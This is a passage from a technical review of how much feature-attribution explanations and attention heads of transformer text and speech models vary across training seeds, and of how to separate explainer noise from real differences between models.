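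With 49 other words instead of nine, the same random scores give a correlation of about 0.96. Loncour similarly found slightly lower agreement for 50-word texts than for ten-word ones. In 100 random pairings of a short text with a long one, the confidence intervals overlapped in only 12. In the long text that the thesis examines more closely, the name still came first in every run, so the greater length added noise without changing the main reason for the decision.

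Loncour and colleagues also shuffled the words of each ten-word sentence and trained new models on the shuffled text. Agreement fell only slightly, but the drop was statistically significant for all but one of the 80 texts. They suspect that transformers learn weak relations between words even when these are useless for the task, and that LRP reveals them.

With 100 runs, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so this difference shouldn't carry much weight. Replacing "James" with "Jane" also lowered agreement. The drop was larger for the sentences with "John" than for those with "Jane", which Loncour could not explain. In 50-word texts, shuffling made no clear difference.

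### A class without a clue

In the second experiment, one class still contained "John". In the other class, a random common word replaced the name, which produced sentences like "be is going to the beach tomorrow". The only intended sign of this class was the absence of "John", which LRP can't highlight because it scores only the words that are present. Agreement remained almost perfect for the sentences with "John" but dropped to about 0.7 for the others, or about 0.5 between two individual runs.

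This comparison is unusually well controlled. The explanations for both classes come from the same runs, and the texts match in language and length, so the gap must come from whether the name is present. The gap also fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier finding that attention varied most on the discharge summaries of patients without diabetes.

The value of 0.7 is probably too high for a class with no clue. On average, the explanations gave the most importance to the random word that had replaced the name, so the models had apparently learned to detect a word that didn't fit. Loncour therefore tried deleting the name from 50-word texts. Agreement then averaged about 0.6, and the lowest value was 0.45. Deletion also leaves a possible clue, because it breaks the grammar and makes the text one word shorter, but the words next to the gap didn't receive unusually high scores.

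Even 0.6 is far above the zero expected for unrelated explanations, but some of this agreement may have little to do with the task. Words at the beginning and end of the ten-word sentences tended to score higher than others, and in a separate test, adding a final period raised the last word's score. All the runs start from the same pretrained model, so they can share such tendencies even when they reach a decision for different reasons.

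The two experiments support only part of the redundancy account, in which runs differ because several words would each be enough for the right label. As the account predicts, explanations agree when one word carries all the evidence. It also predicts that agreement falls as the number of sufficient words rises, but neither experiment varied that number. The missing-name result points to a separate cause, since the problem there is a lack of words to highlight. Loncour suggests testing sentences with several decisive words as a next step.

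### Abstracts, news and film reviews

The third experiment compared two real tasks. One was to tell 5,000 astrophysics abstracts from 5,000 mathematics abstracts, all from arXiv, and the other was to tell news from opinion. Explanations were significantly more stable for the abstracts, but the tasks differ in almost every respect:

| | Abstracts | News and opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | French |
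| Pretrained model | RoBERTa | CamemBERT |
| Average length (tokens) | 148 | 339 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | about 96% |

Loncour and colleagues think the main reason is that the two sciences differ more sharply in vocabulary. They acknowledge that length and language may also contribute.

If vocabulary is the reason, that counts against a simple version of the redundancy account. An astrophysics abstract probably contains several words that rarely occur in mathematics, so different runs could rely on different ones. Yet explanations are more stable for the abstracts, which suggests that several strong clues reduce stability less than a mixture of weak ones does. Runs that start from the same pretrained model may also rely on the strong clues in similar proportions.

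The thesis compares two tasks that have more in common. Both use CamemBERT, LRP and short French texts. One task is to tell news from opinion in articles cut to at most 100 tokens, and the other is to tell positive from negative film reviews of about 50 words from the website AlloCiné. Accuracy was 90.9 percent for the articles and 87.5 percent for the reviews. Agreement was around 0.5 for the reviews and slightly higher for the articles. Loncour concludes that the difficulty of a task doesn't determine the stability of its explanations, although the 3.4-point gap in accuracy is too small for a strong test.

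Explanations from two runs correlate at only about 0.25 on these film reviews, against Wu and Ong's 0.81 for LRP on English film reviews, so sentiment alone doesn't make LRP explanations stable. The different versions of LRP, or the way Wu and Ong may have combined scores from different texts, are now more likely reasons why they found much higher agreement than Bogaert's group.

In the news-versus-opinion task, explanations were more stable for news articles. Loncour had expected the opposite because opinion pieces contain more expressive language. The missing-name experiment would also suggest the opposite if a news article were just a text without signs of opinion. But news articles may have their own clues, which follow a standard pattern, while opinion pieces express judgments in more varied ways.

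### Do human readers agree more than the runs?

The study with 42 human readers found the same difference between news and opinion for CamemBERT, but not for people. Bogaert and colleagues asked the readers, 26 of them journalism students, to classify ten press excerpts and highlight the words behind each choice, using three levels of importance. Counting all words, agreement among the 100 CamemBERT runs was between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. The readers were slightly more consistent on opinion than on news.

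The readers also found opinion easier to recognize. Only one of them labeled any of the five opinion excerpts as news, but they disagreed on four of the five news excerpts. Six of the 40 readers labeled one of those four as opinion.

The highlighted words suggest why people and models differ. In one news excerpt, readers mainly marked sources, figures and dates, while the runs put more weight on quotation marks and the verb *commente* ("comments"). In an opinion piece, readers marked judgmental verbs such as *gausser* ("mock"), while the runs favored connectives such as *toutefois* ("however") and *car* ("because"). Quotation marks and reporting verbs recur in many news articles, which may make the runs' explanations of news more stable, but the study didn't test this.

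People agreed with one another more than the runs did on the single most important word, and their agreement dropped much less when the comparison narrowed from all words to the top word. The runs' agreement rose as the explanations included more words, leveling off at about 20 words for opinion texts and 60 for news.

Part of this rise comes from the measure. Two one-word explanations correlate at 1 if they contain the same word and at about 0 if they don't, so a tiny change that swaps the top two words counts as complete disagreement. In the long "John" text, however, all the runs agreed on the top word, and agreement at first fell as the explanations included more words. The top word is the most stable part of an explanation when one word decides the label, but the least stable for news and opinion.

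The comparison favors the readers in two ways. The ten excerpts came from a group of 16 that all the students had labeled the same way, so they were easy for people but not necessarily for CamemBERT. The readers could also give several words the same level of importance. When the researchers converted the runs' scores to the same few levels, agreement on the top word rose and agreement on all words fell, which brought the runs closer to the readers. The researchers warn that ties alone can raise a correlation.

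The opinion excerpt that split the runs 43 to 57 contains both a quotation and strong judgments. The 57 runs that labelled it news most consistently highlighted *autorise* ("authorizes"), the main verb of the quotation. The 43 that labelled it opinion most often highlighted *raison*, from *avoir raison de* ("to be right to"), which was also the readers' top choice. The two groups shared almost no top words except the opening quotation mark and the first word, *Aujourd'hui* ("today"), which may score highly only because of their position. This disagreement is easier to interpret than most because the explanations differ along with the labels, and each group's words suit its label.

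### Sentences instead of words

If runs divide credit differently among words that support the same label, as in the earlier two-word example, grouping those words into larger units should hide some of the difference. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tested this in *More Than Words* by scoring whole sentences.

The researchers used the same four pretrained models as the group's earlier study, again with two runs per model and dataset. Their main method was SHAP, which they adapted to remove whole sentences instead of single tokens. They then measured how much the top 25 percent of sentences overlapped between the two runs, and compared this with the overlap for the top 25 percent of tokens. The table shows the median difference in Jaccard similarity, multiplied by 100. Positive values mean sentences were more stable.

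| Dataset | Sentences per text | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10 | +20 | +5 | +14 | +22 |
| Medical abstracts | 8 | +15 | +11 | +9 | +17 |
| Wikipedia articles | 117 | −25 | −19 | −25 | −4 |

With BERT, the top sentences were identical across seeds in 53 percent of the film reviews, while the top tokens never were. Chance can't explain the agreement on sentences, because two random choices of two sentences out of ten would match only about 2 percent of the time.

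Some of the gain comes from SHAP rather than the trained models. A ten-sentence review has only 1,024 possible sentence combinations, fewer than the 2,068 samples the team allowed, so SHAP can calculate exact scores. With hundreds of tokens, it can only sample a small fraction of the combinations. When the team explained the same model ten times, overlap on film reviews was 62 to 67 points higher for sentences than for tokens, so token overlap can't have exceeded 0.38 for a typical review. The group's earlier study had found more overlap than that between two different runs, perhaps because it used the same random deletions for both. Token-level SHAP scores seem to contain a lot of sampling noise.

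Integrated Gradients is a cleaner test because it involves no sampling. Summing its token scores within each sentence raised the overlap on film reviews by 13 to 23 points for three of the four models and lowered it by 2 points for RoBERTa. So for texts of this length, the seed itself usually affects sentence scores less than token scores.

Larger units don't always make explanations more stable. When models classified Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral, sentences were less stable than tokens with SHAP and no more stable with Integrated Gradients. Zafar and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possibility is that a promotional article repeats its tone in many sentences, so runs can rely on different sentences just as they rely on different words in a short review.

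Sentence explanations are also less precise. Changing BERT's label for a film review required removing 15 percent of the text when token scores guided the removal, but 61 percent when sentence scores did. When paid annotators classified film reviews themselves, they were correct 84 percent of the time with highlighted sentences, 80 percent with highlighted words and 87 percent with no highlights. The difference between sentences and words was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

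### Time spans in speech

The choice of unit matters even more for speech, where the input is a continuous signal. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 with nine seeds per task. The tasks were identifying a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker among 40 people, and recognizing the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99 percent on every task. For each pair of runs, they took the 20 percent of the input that each explanation ranked as most important and measured how much the two selections overlapped. Random selections would overlap by 20 percent on average.

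When the explanations scored very short stretches of sound, overlap between runs was mostly below 60 percent (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.43). Integrated Gradients usually had the highest overlap, reaching about 70 percent for gender in one setting. LIME was often barely above chance, probably in part because it estimates the effects of many short stretches from random samples.

Averaging the scores over each spoken word didn't help, although adding up token scores had often helped with written sentences. Agreement rose clearly only for the commands, and only when the team replaced one whole word at a time with silence and measured the effect on the output.

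Shen and colleagues explain this by where the evidence lies. The meaning of a command depends on particular words, so removing one of them changes the output, and explanations from different runs have little room to differ. But a voice may be recognizable throughout a recording, so different runs can rely on different parts of it equally well. Among the commands, location was less stable than action or object, possibly because it had more redundant words.

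Of these studies, this one best supports the redundancy account. Accuracy was almost perfect on all the tasks, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the differences. But the commands came from a different dataset than the recordings for the voice tasks, and the team didn't measure how many parts of a recording were enough to identify a speaker.

### Frozen and quantized models

As described earlier, CamemBERT's explanations vary less when training changes only the classification head. In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations* (2024), Bogaert and Standaert asked whether the number of bits affected by fine-tuning predicts how stable the explanations are. They compared models frozen in this way with fully fine-tuned ones on the news-versus-opinion task. They also quantized both kinds, storing most of the weights with 4 bits each.

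| Model | Bits affected by fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | 3.5 billion | 96.0% |
| Fully fine-tuned, then quantized | 74 million | 96.1–96.7% |
| Frozen | 18 million | 96.0% |
| Frozen, then quantized | 2.4 million | 95.1–95.2% |

Across 100 equivalent runs, freezing again reduced the variation in word scores, but quantizing did not, although it cut the number of bits by a factor of almost 50 in the fully fine-tuned models. In the frozen models, quantizing tended to increase the variation. The detailed results cover only one short and one long text.

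The failure of quantization is not very surprising, because Bogaert and Standaert applied it after training, when the runs had already diverged. Rounding the weights doesn't undo that divergence. Fine-tuning a model that is already quantized might give a different result.

Freezing also changes which words the explanations highlight. In the short text, the frozen runs gave more weight to *Policiers* ("police officers"), and the fully fine-tuned runs to *Selon les journalistes* ("according to the journalists").

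Bogaert and Standaert warn that freezing hides the sensitivity more than it removes it. The frozen part also came from a training run, and pretraining with another seed might change the explanations just as much. Testing this would require pretraining the model many times, which takes far more compute than repeating the fine-tuning.

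## Is it the model that differs, or only the explanation?

Two runs can have different explanations because they rely on different words. They can also rely on the same words and still get different explanations, if the attribution method samples at random or reacts to details of a network that don't affect its decisions. Both may be true at once. The two accounts predict different results in three tests:

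| Test | If only the explanations differ | If the models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one run twice | the two explanations may differ as much as those of two runs | they differ less than those of two runs |
| Give both runs unusual sentences | both make the same mistakes | they make different mistakes |
| Delete the words that matter most to one run | both react alike | the other run reacts less |

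### Explaining one model twice

LIME and Kernel SHAP sample at random, so their scores can change even when the model and the input stay the same. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) showed this in *SAM* for image classifiers, where LIME hides patches of similar pixels instead of words. LIME's maps often changed when only its own random seed changed.

The number of patches seemed to matter far more than the seed. To score a map, the team added pixels to a blank image in order of importance and recorded how quickly the classifier recognized the object. Changing the number of patches made the average score vary 130 times as much as changing the seed did. But this average covers 1,735 images, so most of the random errors cancel out. The seed's relative effect is probably larger for a single image.

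Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared the two sources of variation using tables of data, such as loan applications, instead of text. In one condition, they retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explainer's settings fixed. In the other, they kept one trained model and ran SHAP five times. SHAP fills in values for the features it treats as missing, and each run took those values from a different random sample of 100 training records.

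The next table shows how often two SHAP explanations of the same model, a transformer designed for tabular data, disagreed substantially about the top three features. A disagreement counts as substantial if it exceeds a reference value that the team obtained by randomly disturbing a ranking.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of explanations above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
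| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature differed in 43 percent of the pairs. On the two small datasets, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96 percent of the explanations, so most of the changes there affected lower ranks. The scores changed little on any dataset, so the rankings probably changed because several features had similar scores.

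On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, but on the two large ones it changed them less. Hwang and colleagues suggest that models vary more when there is little training data. If so, either source of variation can be the larger one, and researchers have to measure both for each task.

These percentages don't carry over to text, because the noise comes from a different source. With ten features or fewer, SHAP can test every combination, so on three of the four datasets the variation came from the sampled training records. Text explainers usually replace a missing word with a fixed placeholder, which avoids this variation. But a text of 40 words has about a trillion combinations, and SHAP can test only a tiny fraction of them.

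Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured this kind of noise on text. They trained 20 recurrent networks on AG News, whose texts average 43 words, and explained each text ten times with each network. The table shows the average distance between two explanations of the same text by the same network:

| Samples per explanation | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
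|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.047 | 65,000 |
| 50 | 0.033 | 334,000 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 6,390,000 |
| 150 | 0.018 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 0.012 | 0.95 |

LIME's error halves when the sample is four times as large, as with an ordinary random estimate. Kernel SHAP breaks down with small samples, probably because it can't reliably estimate one score per word from so few altered texts. It also broke down on tabular data when there were fewer samples than features. Captum, a popular software library, defaults to 25 samples for Kernel SHAP and 50 for LIME, according to Müller and colleagues.

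Even the distance of 0.95 at 300 samples is large, because Kernel SHAP's scores for a text add up to the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. The noise is therefore about as large as the effect the scores are supposed to divide among the words.

More consistent explanations are not necessarily better. Hwang and colleagues also tested a version of SHAP that summarizes the training records into a few typical ones, and it gave nearly the same scores every time. But when they compared its top three features with those from all the training records, 78 to 90 percent of the comparisons on Give Me Some Credit exceeded the reference value.

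### How to separate the noise from the seed

The simplest control is to explain the same run at least twice, with a new explainer seed each time. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), for example, computes the original model's attributions twice to show how much of the variation comes from sampling.

The results can also correct a correlation between runs. Suppose each explanation consists of the scores the method would give with unlimited samples, plus independent noise of equal size in both runs. The noise then lowers the correlation between two runs and the correlation between two explanations of one run by the same factor. That gives

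correlation without noise = correlation between runs / correlation between explanations of one run

If explanations of two different runs correlate at 0.60 and two explanations of the same run correlate at 0.75, the correlation between runs would be 0.80 without the explainer's noise (0.60 / 0.75). The explainer would then account for half of the apparent disagreement, because the distance from a perfect correlation of 1 would fall from 0.40 to 0.20.

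Using the same explainer seed for both runs is an inadequate control. Both runs then receive the same random deletions, so their explanations may share some of the same error and make the runs appear more alike than they are.

Deterministic methods don't need this correction. Random sampling in the explainer can't have caused the differences between runs that earlier sections reported for attention weights, gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP. It may have caused some of the differences found with LIME and SHAP.

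### Exaggerated differences

A deterministic method can still turn a negligible difference between two networks into a large difference between their explanations. Suppose two models take two numbers as input, and their outputs are related by

output of B = output of A + 0.01 × sin(100(x₁ − x₂))

The two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, however, model B's gradient is 1 higher for x₁ and 1 lower for x₂ than model A's. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same differences, because the slope of the added term is constant along the whole path. With either method, the inputs could therefore rank in opposite orders for the two models.

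Real networks needn't contain such a regular ripple, but their gradients can be very sensitive to small changes in the input. When Bansal and colleagues added slight noise to images, the gradient maps of ordinary classifiers changed much more than those of classifiers trained to resist such noise. The rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 36 times as high for the resistant classifiers.

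Exact SHAP scores can't exaggerate in this way. A word's score is a weighted average of the changes in output when the word joins different sets of other words. If two models' outputs differ by at most ε on every shortened version of a text, each of these changes differs between the models by at most 2ε, and so does the score. So if the exact score of "warm" is 0.4 higher in one run than in another, the two models' outputs must differ by at least 0.2 on some shortened version of the text, although it may be one that nobody would write.

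This argument doesn't apply to sampled scores. The sentence-level SHAP scores for short film reviews, discussed earlier, were exact, but that study compared only which sentences ranked highest. A different ranking could reflect a tiny difference in scores. (Zafar and colleagues' untrained-model test doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares a trained model with a partly random one, not two trained models that may decide alike.)

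### Different methods, same model

Attribution methods also disagree on a single model, where differences in training can't be the cause. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) and on DistilBERT, using 500 texts from each of five datasets, and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the rank correlation described earlier.

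These results are for film-review sentences. DeepLIFT scores words by comparing the network's activations with those for a neutral input. Grad-SHAP approximates SHAP using Integrated Gradients, and Deep SHAP approximates it using DeepLIFT.

| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| DeepLIFT and LIME | 0.47 | 0.06 |
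| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP | 0.87 | 0.45 |

Kendall's τ averaged 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT across all five datasets, excluding attention and comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant. The measure counts every word, including many that hardly matter, which may lower the values. But Neely's group reports similar results with two other correlation measures in the extended version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022).

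Neely and colleagues argue that several rankings of words may be equally faithful, because each captures only a small part of a model's behavior, so they don't conclude that most of the methods are wrong. In the earlier example of a review with two words of praise, either of which is enough, SHAP gives each word half of the credit, but removing one word at a time would suggest that neither matters. Both results are correct, because the methods measure different things. They therefore argue against judging a method by its agreement with others, which is how Jain and Wallace had judged attention.

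Disagreement between explanation methods can't account for why two runs differ under the same method, but it limits what one can conclude from the difference. If LRP ranks different words first in two runs, the runs differ in whatever LRP measures, and they might look more alike under another method. A result that holds for several unrelated methods is therefore more convincing.

### Two attempts to separate model and method

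Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, argue that the models are to blame. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits and chest X-rays several times, changing the seed, the data order or the dropout. They then trained a simple second classifier to tell, from an explanation alone, which of two runs it belonged to. If M is this classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the two runs is

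1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 if the second classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. The table shows averages over pairs of runs:

| Model | Images | Method | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | digits | SHAP | 94% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | digits | SHAP | 22% |
| Convolutional network | digits | SHAP | 7% |
| ResNet-18 | digits | SHAP | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | SHAP | 33% |
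| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 17% |

The 33 percent reflects how easily the second classifier can tell the two X-ray models' explanations apart, not how much the explanations differ, so it doesn't mean that the models share a third of their important pixels. If one run always scored a particular pixel very slightly higher than the other, the classifier could be right every time, and consistency would be zero even though the maps looked identical.

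The measure has the advantage, which Watson and colleagues don't mention, that the second classifier can't use noise that varies independently from image to image to tell the runs apart, because such noise looks the same in both. Low consistency must therefore come from a systematic difference between the two sets of explanations. For SHAP, that difference could still come from the explainer rather than the model if each run had its own sample of background images.

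The support vector machine is a useful comparison because retraining it changes very little. Its SHAP explanations were highly consistent across retraining runs, so SHAP doesn't automatically make retrained models look different. But a support vector machine differs from a deep network in other ways that may make it easier to explain.

The paper's own argument is weaker. Watson and colleagues found only weak correlations (0.4 and −0.3) between consistency and two measures of explanation quality. They reason that if the explanations are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the models. But the weak correlations don't establish that the explanations are faithful, and they come from a small number of model designs. The paper also reports a difference of exactly zero when models are compared with themselves, but doesn't say whether the team reran SHAP for this comparison. If they didn't,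 they were comparing a set of scores with itself, and the difference had to be zero.

Further evidence comes from the networks' internal activations. In convolutional networks trained with different seeds, the final layers were very similar and the middle layers much less so. This shows that the networks differ internally, but not that they base their decisions on different parts of the image. (The next section looks at the internal differences between attention heads.)

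Müller and colleagues separated the sources of disagreement more carefully. They measured how much each explanation method varies on one model, then compared different models using the same method, and then different methods on the same model. Besides the 20 text classifiers, they trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets. The networks differed only in their initial weights and saw the data in the same order. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5 percent of the best and compared explanations only where two networks chose the same label.

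The networks' output probabilities were nearly identical, but their explanations usually differed a lot when the researchers compared the top features. Comparing the scores themselves often gave a different result, and the dataset and explanation method determined which comparison showed the larger difference. On the tabular data, gradient-based scores were often quite close.

The Kernel SHAP results for text are hard to use because so much noise remained at 300 samples. Plain gradients don't have this problem, and Integrated Gradients had largely converged at the number of steps the team chose, so the differences found with these two methods must come from the trained networks. The study didn't test behavior, so it doesn't show whether these differences affect how the networks decide.

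### Different labels for ordinary texts

If two runs label the same text differently, the models differ, and no attribution method is needed to see it. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens in RoBERTa. On three of their tasks, the five runs were almost equally accurate:

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Average agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two questions duplicates? | 92.0% | 0.07 | 96.0% |
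| Does a sentence answer a question? | 94.5% | 0.16 | 96.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% |

Runs with nearly the same accuracy thus disagree on 3 to 5 percent of the examples. They still disagree far less than they would by chance. If two runs made independent mistakes on the duplicate questions, they would disagree on about 15 percent of them.

Agreement was lowest, at 68 percent, on a small test of cause and effect called COPA. Accuracy there had a standard deviation of nearly 13 points, so some runs had probably failed to learn the task. The paper also highlights MRPC, the paraphrase task, as a case where accuracy hides disagreement, but the figure it gives must be an error. It reports that two runs were both right on only 52 percent of the examples. Average accuracy was 90 percent, and two runs with that accuracy must both be right on at least 80 percent.

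Zhou and colleagues found that agreement tends to rise with the amount of training data (correlation 0.41), but a correlation that size could easily arise by chance with only 13 tasks.

Two runs can choose different labels for nearly the same reasons. If one run gives a text a 51 percent probability of being positive and another gives it 49 percent, they choose opposite labels but may weigh every word almost identically. McCoy and colleagues found eight examples that exactly half of their 100 BERT runs got right, and suggest that these lie close to a decision boundary that is similar in all the runs.

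Jordan's 1,000 runs of the smaller BERT model on MRPC also suggest that many disagreements are accidental. Accuracy on the actual test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, far more than the 0.21 points he attributes to real differences in quality. The top 15 percent of runs on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data, so most of the apparently better runs had been lucky with the particular examples.

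### Different rules for unusual sentences

The clearest evidence that equally accurate text models can decide differently comes from McCoy's 100 BERT runs. The sentences with swapped subjects and objects described earlier are one of 30 types of example in a test called HANS. The table shows them alongside four other types in which the second sentence contains only words from the first but doesn't follow from it:

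| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
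| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

When the roles in a sentence are swapped, a run that scores 0 percent always answers that the first sentence implies the second, while a run that scores 66 percent often answers correctly that it does not. The runs gave different answers to the same words, so they must differ in how they use word order or grammar. These results come from the runs' answers alone, so neither sampling noise nor exaggerated gradients can explain them.

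*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why models fail on unusual inputs. Sometimes the training data reward a misleading clue, so every run learns it and fails in the same way. In other cases the cause is underspecification, and the random seed helps determine which solution a run learns. Tests on specially chosen inputs can distinguish these cases, because the scores of underspecified runs vary from run to run instead of all dropping together.

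Both kinds of failure seem to occur on HANS. All 100 runs failed almost completely on the passive sentences in the last row, which suggests a shared weakness. On the other four types, accuracy varied widely with the seed. D'Amour and colleagues report seed-dependent behavior in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, so the problem is not specific to BERT.

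Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found traces of the same division in the models' weights. They took pairs of McCoy's runs and mixed their weights in different proportions, which gives the networks on the straight line between the two. They then measured the loss of these mixtures on ordinary validation data, looking for the barriers described earlier. For two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the height of the barrier is the largest value of

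loss(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [α × loss(θ₁) + (1 − α) × loss(θ₂)]

for any α between 0 and 1. If both runs have a loss of 0.5 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is 0.2.

Barriers were small between two runs that both did well on the overlap sentences or both did badly, but large between a good run and a bad one. Juneja and colleagues grouped all the runs by the highest barrier on any part of the line between each pair. This gave two clusters that largely match the two groups mentioned at the start. Runs in the larger cluster use syntax, while those in the smaller one treat a sentence more like a bag of words.

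BERT models trained to recognize duplicate questions formed similar clusters, which differed in how well their models handled changes in word order. Longer training didn't generally move runs from one cluster to the other. Runs near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger cluster, but those near the center of either cluster moved further into it.

Juneja and colleagues also found a significant difference between the clusters in accuracy on ordinary data. The division between clusters isn't sharp, because runs near the boundary behave somewhat like those on the other side. Even so, McCoy's 100 runs all lie within 1.2 percentage points of one another in ordinary accuracy, and they differ far more on HANS.

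These differences probably also affect how the runs handle ordinary sentences. In one of McCoy's examples, the task is to judge whether "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". A rule based on grammar and a rule based on shared words both give the correct answer, yes. Two runs could therefore agree on this pair for different reasons, and the difference would show only on an unusual sentence.

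However, neither study compared word attributions. Their results show that fine-tuned models can use different rules, but not that a particular difference between two explanations reflects those rules. A list of important words may not even show a difference in rules, since a model that uses word order and one that ignores it can depend on the same words.

### Deleting one run's words from the other run's text

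A more direct test would take a text that runs A and B label the same way, delete the words that A's explanation ranks highest, and measure how far each run's probability for that label falls. It would then do the same with B's top words and with an equal number of random words.

If only the explanations differ, deleting the words highlighted for run A should affect run B about as much as deleting B's own highlighted words. If the runs rely on different words, deleting A's words should affect A strongly and B only a little more than deleting random words would. The two-word linear model from earlier, in which run A relied more on "warm" and run B more on "funny", shows the second pattern. Deleting "warm" lowers run A's score from 2 to 0.6 but run B's only to 1.6, so if a score above 1 means "positive", only run A's label changes.

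If deleting A's top words doesn't affect A more than deleting random words does, the explanation is poor and the result for B means little. If several words are each enough for the label, deleting one may change nothing in either run, so one should also delete them in groups. Deletions also leave the text ungrammatical, and the two runs might react differently to the broken grammar rather than to the missing words. Replacing words with neutral ones would help to check this.

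None of the seed studies described here ran this test. Bansal and colleagues, Zafar and colleagues, and others deleted or replaced parts of the input, but only to check an explanation against the model it came from. The closest is the input-reduction experiment described earlier, in which a second model usually made the same prediction from the few remaining words. This suggests the two models relied on much of the same evidence, but they had different designs, and the experiment didn't compare their explanations.

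McCoy's 100 BERT runs would be a good place to start, because their weights are public and their behavior on HANS is already known. Researchers could check whether deleting words affects runs from the same cluster more similarly than runs from different clusters, and whether explanations are also more similar within a cluster.

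## Do attention heads differ between language models trained from scratch with different seeds?

Language models trained from scratch with different seeds develop many of the same kinds of attention head at about the same point in training. But the layer where a head appears can differ, and so can its exact attention pattern, especially in the middle of the network.

When two runs are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, head 5 of layer 3 starts out the same in both. Models trained from scratch with different seeds lack this common start, so they may not develop the same "circuits", small groups of heads and other components that together perform a task. Most circuit studies describe a single trained model, so they don't show whether another run would contain the same circuit.

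### Matching heads by what they attend to

Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Like the hidden units described earlier, heads can swap places without changing what the network computes.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, by Karan Bali and colleagues, matches heads between runs by their attention weights. A head's weights on a text form a table in which each row shows how one token's attention is divided between itself and the tokens before it. Later tokens are excluded because these models are trained to predict the next token. When two models process the same text, a given cell refers to the same two tokens in both, whereas the coordinates of their internal vectors don't correspond.

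The team picks one run as the anchor and compares each of its heads with the heads in the same layer of another run. If A and B are the two tables, each written out as one long list of numbers, their cosine similarity is

cos(A, B) = Σₖ AₖBₖ / ( √Σₖ Aₖ² × √Σₖ Bₖ² )

The similarity is 1 for identical tables and 0 if the two heads never attend to the same token. The team averages it over 100 prompts and keeps the best match in the layer. A head's stability is the average of its best matches over all the other runs. Two anchor heads can have the same best match, so a high score means that the other run has a similar head, not that the two layers contain the same set of heads.

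Bali and colleagues tested 26 architectures. Of these, 24 are small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer. Half of them lack the usual feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The team trained each small design with two optimizers. The other two architectures are versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 124 million parameters. The team ran each small architecture 50 times and each version of GPT-2 small 5 times, which produced 1,210 trained models.

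### The unstable middle

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, stability averaged 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and was higher again near the output. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40 to 80 percent of the way through the network. Models with more layers had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Each of these profiles comes from comparing one anchor run with the others, so a different anchor might give a somewhat different profile.

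Some heads might score poorly only because their counterparts are in a neighboring layer. When the team also let heads match across layers, stability rose only slightly, so counterparts in other layers explain little of the dip. Most of the best matches were still in the same layer, although matches in neighboring layers were more common for middle-layer heads.

The team also switched off heads one at a time and measured the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In the later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more. This would be a problem for circuit research, because the most important heads would be the hardest to find again in another run. But the correlations within layers were small and noisy, and each came from only 8 to 16 heads.

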